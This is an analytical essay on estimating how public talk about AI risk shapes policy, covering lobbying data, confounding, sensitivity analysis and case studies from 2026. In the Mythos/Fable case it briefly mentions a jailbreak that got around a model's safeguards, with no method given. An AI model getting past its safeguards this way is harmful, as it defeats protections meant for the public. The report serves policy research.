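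Other influence is legal but not covered by the LDA. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how a trade group for data centres seeks influence through consultations held by PJM, which operates the electricity market in all or part of 13 states. A former chairman of the federal energy regulator runs the consulting firm that represents the group there. None of this appears in lobbying data, though it could affect where companies build data centres and who pays for the power.

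State lobbying is probably the largest gap in the records for a study of AI laws, because the states have enacted far more of them than Congress. Federal totals are poor evidence of the pressure on legislators in California or New York. Each state also has its own register, with its own definitions and deadlines, so researchers comparing states must first work out whether a difference in reported lobbying only reflects different reporting rules.

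Money can also pass through corporations or nonprofits before it is spent. According to an Intercept investigation cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through recently formed companies in Delaware. One watchdog group argues that the arrangement violated federal disclosure rules. Sledge reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. A nonprofit can spend such a gift on advertisements about AI policy that name no candidate, and those advertisements need not appear in FEC records. Many nonprofits don't have to name their donors, and the public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it.

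Public relations campaigns and grants to think tanks and advocacy groups also fall largely outside both systems. Tax returns show some grants, often more than a year late. These omissions are a particular problem here because such money often pays for talk. A grant to an advocacy group can fund a report on the dangers of AI, the press coverage of that report and the expert who repeats it at a hearing. A researcher who measures spending only from LDA filings would record more AI risk talk that quarter and no change in spending.

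## When controlling for lobbying helps and when it misleads

Controlling for lobbying can make estimates of how AI risk talk affects policy less accurate, depending on why lobbying and talk rose together. Many researchers add this control automatically because they think extra controls make a study more cautious.

### Why lobbying and talk rise together

Sometimes lobbying causes both the talk and the policy. Suppose lobbyists for a parents' group persuade a senator to sponsor a bill on companion chatbots. The senator gives speeches about the dangers of chatbots, while the lobbyists separately win over the committee. The speeches will appear to have moved the committee even if no member listened to them. Lobbying is a confounder here, and the researcher should control for it.

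In other cases the talk leads to the lobbying, as when alarming articles frighten companies into hiring lobbyists. Lobbying is then a mediator, and a researcher who wants to estimate the total effect of the talk should not control for it.

Controlling for lobbying that the talk provoked is risky even for a researcher who wants only the direct effect, because companies also hire lobbyists for other reasons. Suppose they hire five whenever alarming articles appear, and another five whenever they learn that a senator is privately planning a bill. Controlling for lobbying means comparing months with the same amount of it. Among months with exactly five new lobbyists, those with articles had no planned bill, and those without articles had one. The articles therefore appear to prevent legislation, although they had no effect on it. Lobbying is both a mediator and a collider here, since the articles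 and the senator's plan both cause it.

One funder may also pay for both lobbying and AI risk talk. Anthropic lobbies Congress directly. It also gave $20 million to the nonprofit associated with Public First to educate the public on AI policy, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If the nonprofit pays for warnings about AI in order to change policy, those warnings are a form of lobbying. If the funder would have bought both or neither, it makes little sense to separate the effect of the warnings from that of lobbying, and the researcher should estimate the effect of the funder's whole effort instead. Controlling for the spending reported under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) would work badly, because a funder with a fixed budget may spend less on lobbyists when it spends more on advertisements.

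Companies that oppose regulation use talk in the same way. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", usually the message that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers did not claim to have measured any effect on policy, but their categories would be useful in a study that measures it, because a researcher could record who paid for each statement and analyse paid and unpaid talk separately.

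### Spending and talk in New York's 12th District

In the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, for example, political spending led to more talk about AI. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay published a week before the vote, he wrote that Leading the Future had named him its main target in November 2025 and pledged at least $10 million against him three weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported in February that the attacks had already cost $1.1 million when Public First's Democratic arm began spending $450,000 to support him.

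By the end, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $19 million for all the AI super PACs that backed him. Other interests also spent heavily. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, put all outside money in the race above $40 million, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores had 35 percent when officials had counted 85 percent of the ballots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

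In his concession speech, Bores said, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," and added that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. By his account, the spending made AI the subject of the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also judged that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. It quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had lifted him. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) found that the advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

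An advertisement attacking an AI safety law is itself talk about AI, so some of this can be established without a poll. Showing that voters came to care more about AI is harder. Bores and Calvin both had reasons of their own to say that the attacks had backfired, and candidates in crowded races often start with low numbers. The friendly advertising also cost about twice as much as the hostile advertising and ran during many of the same months. Rogelberg cites a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

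Spending can also reduce talk. In his essay, Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid AI. Brad Carson, who founded Public First, told NOTUS for *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that his group's spending was meant to keep candidates from fearing the industry's money if they engaged with AI policy. The same attack on Bores might therefore have increased talk about AI in Manhattan and reduced it in other districts, where candidates were watching. A study of this race alone would miss the reduction.

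The race is a poor test of whether the money changed policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Carson as saying, a week before the vote, "We win either way."

The Bores race shows why political spending is hard to place in a causal graph. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who pledged about $3.5 million for Bores, told Brown and colleagues that he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats" against candidates who favour regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. If both are right, each side spent money partly in response to what the other did. The attack money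 would then be a confounder in a study of what Bores's speeches achieved in 2026, but a mediator in a study of the earlier campaign for state AI laws.

### What a badly measured control does

Suppose lobbying really is a confounder, so that the researcher is right to control for it. The control still works fully only if the data measure lobbying well. The *reliability* of a measure, λ, is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in lobbying, with the rest being error. Let ρ be the correlation between talk and real lobbying. If the error is random, the share of the original bias that remains after adding the control is:

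> (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

The share of the bias that remains falls from 100 percent when the measure is pure noise (λ = 0) to zero when it is perfect (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.755, or about 66 percent.

The noisy figure measures real lobbying imperfectly. Because talk is correlated with lobbying, it helps predict what the figure misses, so the estimate for talk includes part of lobbying's effect. This bias is worse when talk and lobbying are strongly correlated.

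| Reliability of the lobbying measure | Bias remaining at ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.7 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 18% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 66% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 82% | 92% |

Nobody knows how reliable the AI lobbying figures are. The dollar amounts seem unreliable, since in one filing Microsoft's spending on AI could be anywhere from about $2,900 to $60,000.

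In the earlier invented example, 100 extra articles add 0.5 strict clauses to a bill, but a product launch brings in five lobbyists at the same time and they remove 0.5. The estimated effect of the articles is zero without a control for lobbying and the true 0.5 with a perfect control. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, the estimate is only 0.17, because two thirds of the error remains. A researcher could then report that the effect of talk is small "even after controlling for lobbying", when the estimate leaves out most of the effect.

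A poor control is often better than none. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) proved that adjusting for a badly measured confounder reduces bias in a wide range of settings. The proof requires the measurement error to be unrelated to the talk and the outcome once real lobbying is held fixed. AI lobbying counts may well break this condition, since public talk encourages lobbyists to label work they were already doing as "AI".

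Suppose that 100 extra articles lead two lobbyists to relabel old work in this way, and that the count has no other errors. The regression then counts those two as new opponents, who would be expected to remove 0.2 clauses. They removed none, so the regression attributes the missing 0.2 to the articles and estimates their effect at 0.7 clauses instead of the true 0.5. The researcher would have to exclude the relabelled filings to correct this, because collecting more bills would not remove the bias.

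### Why the jump in 2023 cannot separate the two

Congressional testimony on AI, the number of AI lobbyists and AI risk talk all jumped in 2023. Putting talk and lobbying into one regression may not show which of them mattered.

As an invented example, suppose that in January 2023 articles on AI risk rise from 100 a month to 500, AI lobbyists from 1,300 to 2,200, and hearings from one a month to five, and that all three then stay at their new levels. The articles could have caused the whole rise in hearings, at one extra hearing per 100 extra articles. Lobbying could have caused it all instead, at one extra hearing a month per 225 extra lobbyists, or each could have caused half. All of these explanations fit the data perfectly, and ten more years at the same levels would not help to choose between them.

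In real data, talk and lobbying can be almost perfectly correlated. If their correlation is 0.95, the margin of error on each estimated effect is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A researcher would need about ten times as many months of data to get the same precision, and AI has not been a major political subject for long enough to provide them. Much of the variation they don't share could also be measurement error.

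Using *lags*, or values from earlier periods, helps a researcher avoid controlling for lobbying that the talk itself provoked. For example, to estimate the effect of talk in the second quarter on hearings in the third, a researcher can control for lobbying in the first, which can't be a response to the later talk. However, lobbyists often hear of a planned bill before the public does, so lobbying can come first without causing anything. Lags also do little to separate talk from lobbying after the jump in 2023, because both stayed high.

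### What data on individual bills can add

Within a month, one AI bill may attract many articles and few lobbyists while another attracts the reverse. Comparing bills introduced in the same month removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, such as the release of GPT-4.

*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison possible for older bills. Its dataset of interest groups' positions, coded partly by GPT-4, covers 12,032 groups and 42,475 bills from 2009 to 2022. How far a bill got correlated strongly with the positions that groups took on it. Lobbying could affect how far bills get, but groups also have more reason to lobby on a bill that is already advancing. The amount of lobbying on a bill therefore partly reflects its prospects.

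Comparing bills within a month also misses any effect that talk has on all AI bills at once. If the pause letter of March 2023 made legislators more willing to vote for any bill that regulated AI, this method would find no effect. It is better for measuring the effect of talk about particular bills, such as a campaign for or against the RAISE Act.

Data on individual bills also let the researcher record which side each group was on. Without this record, lobbying can appear to have no effect when opposing groups spend equally. For example, if each $1 million spent for a bill raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and each $1 million spent against it lowers the chance by 5, equal spending on both sides leaves the chance unchanged.

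| Bill | Spent for | Spent against | Total | Net | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 30% |
| B | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million | $0 | 30% |
| C | $4 million | $0 | $4 million | +$4 million | 50% |
| D | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | −$4 million | 10% |

A regression of passage on total spending shows no effect, while a regression on net spending recovers the 5 points exactly. If a researcher estimating the effect of talk controls for *total* spending, the control will explain nothing and may leave the estimate unchanged. The researcher may then report that the finding "survives controlling for lobbying", although the control did not capture the pressure on either side.

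Recording whether lobbying money was spent for or against a bill doesn't help if the two sides always spend equal amounts, because net spending is then zero on every bill. Either side might lose badly if it stopped spending, but the data would contain no bill on which one side had stopped.

Errors in coding opposition can also distort a measure of net lobbying. Kim and colleagues recorded 79,303 positions in support of bills and only 11,162 against. The opposing positions made up about 4 percent of all the positions in their data, so missing a few thousand of them would change the measure considerably.

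### What researchers know about lobbying's own effect

Researchers would not need to control for lobbying if it had no effect on policy, and some well-known evidence seems to suggest its effect is small.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 federal policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). About 60 percent of the campaigns to change policy failed, and differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. This is a correlation across issues, with no random assignment. The researchers attributed it partly to rich and poor groups often working on the same side, which tends to balance the two sides' resources, and partly to the large advantage of existing policy. Money may also go to the hardest fights. The result is therefore compatible with lobbying being effective but cancelled out by opponents' lobbying, as on bill B in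 the table.

Karam Kang dealt with opposition more directly in a 2016 study of lobbying by the energy sector. She collected federal energy legislation from the 2007–2008 Congress and built a model in which firms on both sides decide how much to spend while taking each other's spending into account. She estimated that lobbying had a real but very small effect on the chance that a policy became law, yet the average return on the money was above 130 percent. A small effect can bring a high return when the stakes are high. If a provision is worth $1 billion to a company, raising its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million. The estimates depend on how well the model describes firms' spending decisions, which is hard to check.

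In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, and found that their revenue fell by 24 percent when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting. These lobbyists lost a contact but kept their knowledge of policy, so this is good evidence that clients pay for access. It doesn't show that access changes laws, since clients could be paying for something that doesn't work.

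Experiments that randomise who gets lobbied can isolate the effect of lobbying more cleanly, but they cover only a few kinds of lobbying. Lobbying's effect may also vary with the amount of AI risk talk. Patrick Balles and colleagues found that members of Congress were more likely to side with special interests when other news distracted the public. A regression that adds lobbying as a separate term assumes that its effect is the same however much talk there is.

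None of these studies concerned AI, but Kang's result suggests that ordinary differences in spending would do little to bias a study of whether AI bills pass. The result is weaker evidence about a campaign as large as the one against Bores, and it doesn't cover influence that never appears in a filing.

### How strong undisclosed influence would have to be

Researchers can't control for phone calls and private grants that nobody recorded. They can calculate how strong such influence would have to be to explain away a result, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. The statisticians Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a widely used method in 2020. As *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) explains, the size of the bias in their version depends on two shares:

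- the share of the variation in talk that the hidden factor explains, after accounting for the controls
- the share of the variation in policy that it explains, after accounting for the controls and the talk

In an invented example, a study of about 400 state AI bills controls for disclosed lobbying and finds that every ten extra articles about a bill raise its strictness score by 0.30 points, with a standard error of 0.10.

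The *robustness value* is the share that a hidden factor would have to explain of both talk and policy to bring the estimate down to zero. To calculate it, divide the estimate by its standard error, which gives 3, and then divide by the square root of the degrees of freedom (the number of bills minus the number of fitted quantities, here taken as 400). The result, f, is 3 / 20 = 0.15. The robustness value is then:

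> ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) = ½ × (0.301 − 0.0225) ≈ 0.14

Undisclosed influence would therefore have to explain about 14 percent of the remaining variation in both coverage and strictness to reduce the estimated effect to zero. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes, a factor that explains less than that share of one must explain more than that share of the other to have the same effect. Explaining about 5 percent of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the usual level.

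Whether 14 percent is a lot depends on how much undisclosed influence could plausibly explain. As a benchmark, the researcher can use disclosed lobbying. Suppose it explains 4 percent of the remaining variation in coverage and 6 percent of that in strictness.

| Undisclosed influence explains | Estimate after allowing for it |
|---|---|
| 4% of coverage and 6% of strictness (same as disclosed lobbying) | 0.20 |
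| 8% and 12% (twice as much) | 0.10 |
| 12% and 18% (three times as much) | −0.01 |

So undisclosed influence would have to explain about three times as much as disclosed lobbying, which is plausible for state AI bills. If the disclosed figures have a reliability of about 0.5, they capture only about half of what real lobbying explains. They also leave out advertising and grants. I would not put much weight on such a finding without better data on state lobbying.

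A hidden influence, however strong, can create a false finding that talk makes bills stricter only if it pushes talk and strictness in the same direction. A foundation that secretly pays for both alarming reports and lobbying for strict bills would do this. Industry lobbyists who turn up when coverage is heavy and weaken the bill would instead hide part of the effect of talk, so the true effect would be larger than 0.30.

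Emily Oster's method, published in 2019, starts from how much the estimate moves when the researcher adds the controls. If good controls hardly change it, hidden factors may not change it much either. Her method also takes account of how much the controls improve the regression's fit, because controls that explain nothing about policy are no test. In its simple, approximate form:

> adjusted estimate = estimate with controls − δ × (fall in the estimate when controls were added) × (fit still to be gained ÷ fit gained from the controls)

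Here δ is how strongly the hidden factors are linked with talk, relative to the observed controls, and fit is the share of the variation in policy strictness that the regression explains. Suppose the controls lowered the estimate from 0.40 to 0.30 and raised the fit from 5 to 20 percent. Oster suggests assuming that a regression with every relevant factor would have 1.3 times the fit of the regression with controls, which is 26 percent here. With δ = 1, the adjusted estimate is then 0.30 − 0.10 × (6 ÷ 15) = 0.26, and the finding looks safe. If the full regression instead had a fit of 100 percent, the adjusted estimate would be 0.30 − 0.10 × (80 ÷ 15) = −0.23.

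The data can't show which of these assumptions is right. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that bias from observed factors need not reveal anything about bias from unobserved ones. That warning applies strongly to AI lobbying, because a company may choose a private channel when it wants to keep something out of its public filings. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists as an open problem the use of expert knowledge to judge how large a bias is plausible. For AI bills, that knowledge could come from interviews with legislative staff about who contacted them, or from emails released under public records laws.

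## How to treat AI incidents and new model releases

Incidents and model releases are easier to see than private lobbying, but a researcher who wants to control for them still has to decide, as with lobbying, why they rose together with AI risk talk. Suppose a chatbot harms a child and a legislature then regulates chatbots. The legislators may have responded to the harm itself or to the news coverage of it. Earlier warnings may also have led a reporter to look for such a case.

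### Three questions about an event

How to treat an event depends partly on whether officials learned of it independently of the coverage. Officials who hear of a problem from a company, the police or an intelligence agency can act without any public talk, and the event is then a separate cause of the policy. If it also prompted the talk, it is a confounder, and the researcher should control for it. If officials learned of it only from the coverage, the event changed policy only by starting the talk, and the researcher should not control for it. Doing so would discard the changes in talk that the event produced, which are some of the most useful for measuring the effect of talk.

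*Would anyone have noticed the event without earlier risk talk?* Warnings can lead people to test models harder, report problems they would otherwise have ignored, or describe an ordinary software failure as an AI incident. An event that became known for these reasons is partly a result of the earlier talk, which makes it a mediator between that talk and policy.

*Does the law address the event itself or a wider risk?* The event largely explains a law that fixes exactly what went wrong. When a law covers much more, something else must have connected the event to the wider risk. That could have been public talk, but it could also have been a bill that an official drafted years earlier, so the answer to this question is weaker evidence than the answers to the other two.

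| What the researcher finds | Role of the event | Control for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials knew of it independently, and it also prompted talk | Rival cause (confounder) | Yes |
| Officials knew of it only through coverage | Start of a chain that runs through talk | No |
| It came to light because of earlier talk | Result of that talk (mediator) | No, when estimating the total effect of the earlier talk |

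As with lobbying, an event can be a mediator of earlier talk and a confounder for later talk.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

In December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The main steps were these:

- 19 November 2025: The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the EU's AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote.
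- Late December: The social network X added an "edit image" button for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Dawn reported that complaints of abuse followed.
- 5 January 2026: A Commission spokesman called sexual images of childlike figures "illegal" and "appalling".
- 8 January: The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned, "If they don't act, we will," as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records.
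- 26 January: The Commission opened a formal investigation. Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*, reported that it would examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks.
- March: Members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban to the omnibus, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announced. By 8 April the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed one too, according to the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026).
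- 7 May: Parliament and Council reached a political agreement. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June.
- 2 December: The ban began to apply.

The evidence on the first question is mixed. The images appeared on a public social network, where officials could have seen them without any news coverage. But posts complaining about the images, which were AI risk talk, appeared there at the same time, so dates can't separate the event from the talk. Thousands of women and teenagers reported that Grok had "undressed" their photos. Any who went straight to the police or a regulator gave officials information that didn't depend on coverage.

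Earlier risk talk did not produce the images. Victims would have objected to them even if nobody had ever warned about AI, because they recognised their own photos and sexual images of minors were already illegal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is narrow. It covers systems intended to make such images or child sexual abuse material, and systems without adequate safeguards for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The second category fits a general chatbot like Grok, but the regulation doesn't name Grok and cites the "widespread use" of such systems as its reason. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connected the ban to global outrage over Grok. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said that the apps humiliate real people, "overwhelmingly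 women". None of these reasons concerns extinction or the loss of control over AI, so the ban is poor evidence that warnings about those dangers work.

The xAI case is better evidence that outrage over a visible harm can change a law. According to European Newsroom, xAI restricted such images in mid-January after prolonged international criticism, and Parliament proposed the ban anyway, so lawmakers wanted more than a fix to one product. But they could add the ban to a bill amending the AI Act that was already before them. Without that bill, the same outrage might have led only to the investigation under existing law. The omnibus bill also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so a researcher who gives the whole regulation a single strictness score would probably miss the ban.

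The AI Act already required regular reviews of its list of prohibited practices, so a ban might have come anyway. To check, a researcher would have to search amendments and position papers from before late December 2025 for proposals of a ban. The best way to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the images would be to compare this app with another nudification app that harmed a similar number of people but attracted less attention.

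### Anthropic's Mythos models and the federal actions of June 2026

The American case involves two policy outcomes ten days apart, and the three questions have different answers for each. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 is a public version with added safeguards.

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would withhold Mythos Preview from general release and give selected organisations access so that they could fix their software. On the same day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, warned the heads of large banks about it.
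- 21 May: President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity but put it off.
- 2 June: Trump signed the order.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5.
- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities apart and switched both models off for everyone.
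- 26 June: Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
- 30 June: Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls, as DW reported.

#### The executive order

A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials about Mythos before its release (*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that the bank meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions", which is a reasonable inference from the timing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Officials were therefore learning about Mythos privately while it was making headlines, so it is a confounder for any claim that the headlines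 led to the order.

The order was also not entirely new, since Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Mythos led the administration to accelerate existing efforts. A sensible counterfactual is therefore that, without Mythos, the order would have come later, perhaps with different contents, so the outcomes to explain are its date and clauses.

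The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no company, model or incident. It cites "new national security considerations" and asks for a voluntary system through which developers can show the government any model with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. Because the order addresses a wider risk than Mythos, public talk about AI risk may have influenced it. But nearly all of the order concerns cybersecurity, so any talk that did was most likely about hacking.

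One clause has a clearer history. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected directly to the president. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that other technology leaders had called Trump too. A study with good data on news coverage but none on such calls would miss what was probably the main reason for the change.

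#### The export controls

The controls followed private warnings. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials before the order. Neither account attributes the decision to a news story or a public campaign. Most coverage of the jailbreak came after the controls, so it cannot have caused them.

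Officials gave several reasons:

- In his letter to Anthropic, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as Fortune (2026) reported.
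- Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

These reasons could all be true, but they don't identify the same cause. The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The legal grounds don't establish the cause either. Mayer Brown notes that the rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Lutnick may have cited those rules because they let him act at once, so the citation is good evidence of which powers he had but weaker evidence of why he used them.

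The second question is the hardest here. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, Amazon's report may have alarmed officials mainly because Anthropic had spent two months warning them and the public that Mythos was dangerous. The jailbreak would then mediate the effect of the April warnings. But an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. On that account, the model's abilities caused the alarm, and the warnings merely described those abilities correctly.

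Some officials may have wanted to act before the jailbreak and used it as an occasion to do so, which complicates both accounts. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, and the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Finding out how the government responded to similar jailbreaks of other companies' models could help test this. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about all the leading models, yet only Anthropic received such a letter.

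Talk may have helped to *end* the controls. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published an open letter asking the government to lift them, which it did 16 days later. However, Anthropic's staff were negotiating with officials almost daily over the same period, and those negotiations are a strong alternative explanation.

### Why incident counts are a poor control

Researchers can control for a monthly count of AI incidents instead of judging events one at a time, but the count can rise either because AI does more harm or because journalists report more of that harm. Two well-known sources are the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both draw on news coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* notes that many of the AI Incident Database's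 sources are newspaper articles. The paper uses 2,724 articles from the database on 529 incidents, or about five per incident.

In the following invented example, officials learn of harm from constituents and the police, and they hold one hearing for every 50 harmful events. News coverage has no effect on the officials.

| Month | Harmful events | Share that newspapers report | Database count | Hearings |
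|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| February | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| March | 200 | 10% | 20 | 4 |

If harm stays constant from January to February but the share of incidents that get reported doubles, the number of incidents in a database doubles too. Anyone who uses that number to measure harm will wrongly conclude that AI became twice as dangerous in a month.

Using the count as a control is worse. The researcher then compares February with March, because their counts are equal. February had twice March's reporting rate and half its hearings, so attention appears to *reduce* hearings. The count is a collider, because both harm and attention raise it. Comparing January with February without using the database would have correctly shown no effect.

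The count can also hide a real effect of coverage. If coverage did lead to more hearings, hearings would rise along with the count, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the rise to incidents.

Comparisons between places have a similar problem. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found that right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets reported most on socioeconomic and environmental risks. Coverage also varied between countries. Two countries with identical harms could therefore have different incident records.

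Natural disasters give a rough idea of how loosely media attention follows severity, because death tolls are recorded separately from news coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, studied 3,769 disasters and more than 135 million articles from 466 news sources. They measured how much more a country's media wrote about another country in the three days after a disaster there. Coverage rose by 7.4 percent after earthquakes and 2.1 percent after wildfires, but they found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. A disaster's type, death toll and duration together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in these increases. In their model, German media give a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that kills 43 in Italy.

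These figures concern foreign news, and domestic coverage may follow severity more closely. But deaths are much easier to count than most harms from AI, so I see little reason to expect coverage of AI incidents to follow severity any better. The weak link between coverage and severity is a problem for incident databases, but if equally severe events often get different coverage, researchers can compare them to see what effect the coverage had.

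Some other measures depend less on the news, though each has its own fault.

| Measure | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | They describe a particular harm and usually when it happened | Coverage can encourage victims to sue, and cases may come years late |
| Regulators' reports | Companies may have to report whether or not a journalist noticed | Reports begin only once a law requires them, and definitions change |
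| Benchmark dates | The first day a model passes a fixed score on a fixed test doesn't depend on headlines | They measure ability, which may lead to no harm, and developers may know the score months earlier |

Researchers should sort court cases by the date of the harm, because publicity may affect when cases are filed. Reports that a law requires, such as the incident reports under New York's RAISE Act, can't explain why that law passed. If the number of incidents in a database doubles while the counts in older court and regulatory records stay flat, the most likely explanation is that reporting increased.

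### Estimating a direct effect when an event is partly a result of talk

Sometimes a researcher wants to estimate how much AI risk talk affected policy without an event as an intermediate step. Suppose newspapers in some states write a lot about the dangers of companion chatbots. Parents then check their children's phones and complain to the state's attorney general, and legislators respond to the complaints. The researcher wants to estimate the coverage's effect on legislators apart from the complaints.

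Adding complaints to an ordinary regression won't give this effect, because coverage raises parents' worry, which leads both to complaints and to pressure on legislators. If the regression leaves out worry, the estimated effect of complaints will include some of the effect of worry. Controlling for worry removes the part of coverage's effect that ran through worry without any complaint.

*Sequential g-estimation* avoids the dilemma by using two regressions. Stijn Vansteelandt developed the method for epidemiology, and Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen introduced it to many political scientists in 2016. It has four steps here:

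1. Regress the number of strict clauses in each state's bill on coverage, complaints, worry and anything relevant that came before the coverage, such as the state's older technology laws. Keep only the estimated effect of complaints.
2. Subtract that effect from the outcome: adjusted clauses = actual clauses − (effect of one complaint × number of complaints).
3. Regress the adjusted clauses on coverage and the earlier factors, leaving out complaints and worry. The estimate for coverage is its direct effect, meaning its effect by every route except complaints.
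4. Repeat the first three steps on many random resamples of the states to get the margin of error. The margin that the second regression reports is wrong because it ignores the uncertainty in the first.

In this invented example, the first-step estimate is that every 100 complaints add one clause. The two groups of states were alike before the coverage.

| | Light coverage | Heavy coverage | Difference |
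|---|---|---|---|
| Strict clauses | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Complaints | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Clauses after subtracting the effect of complaints | 0 | 1 | 1 |

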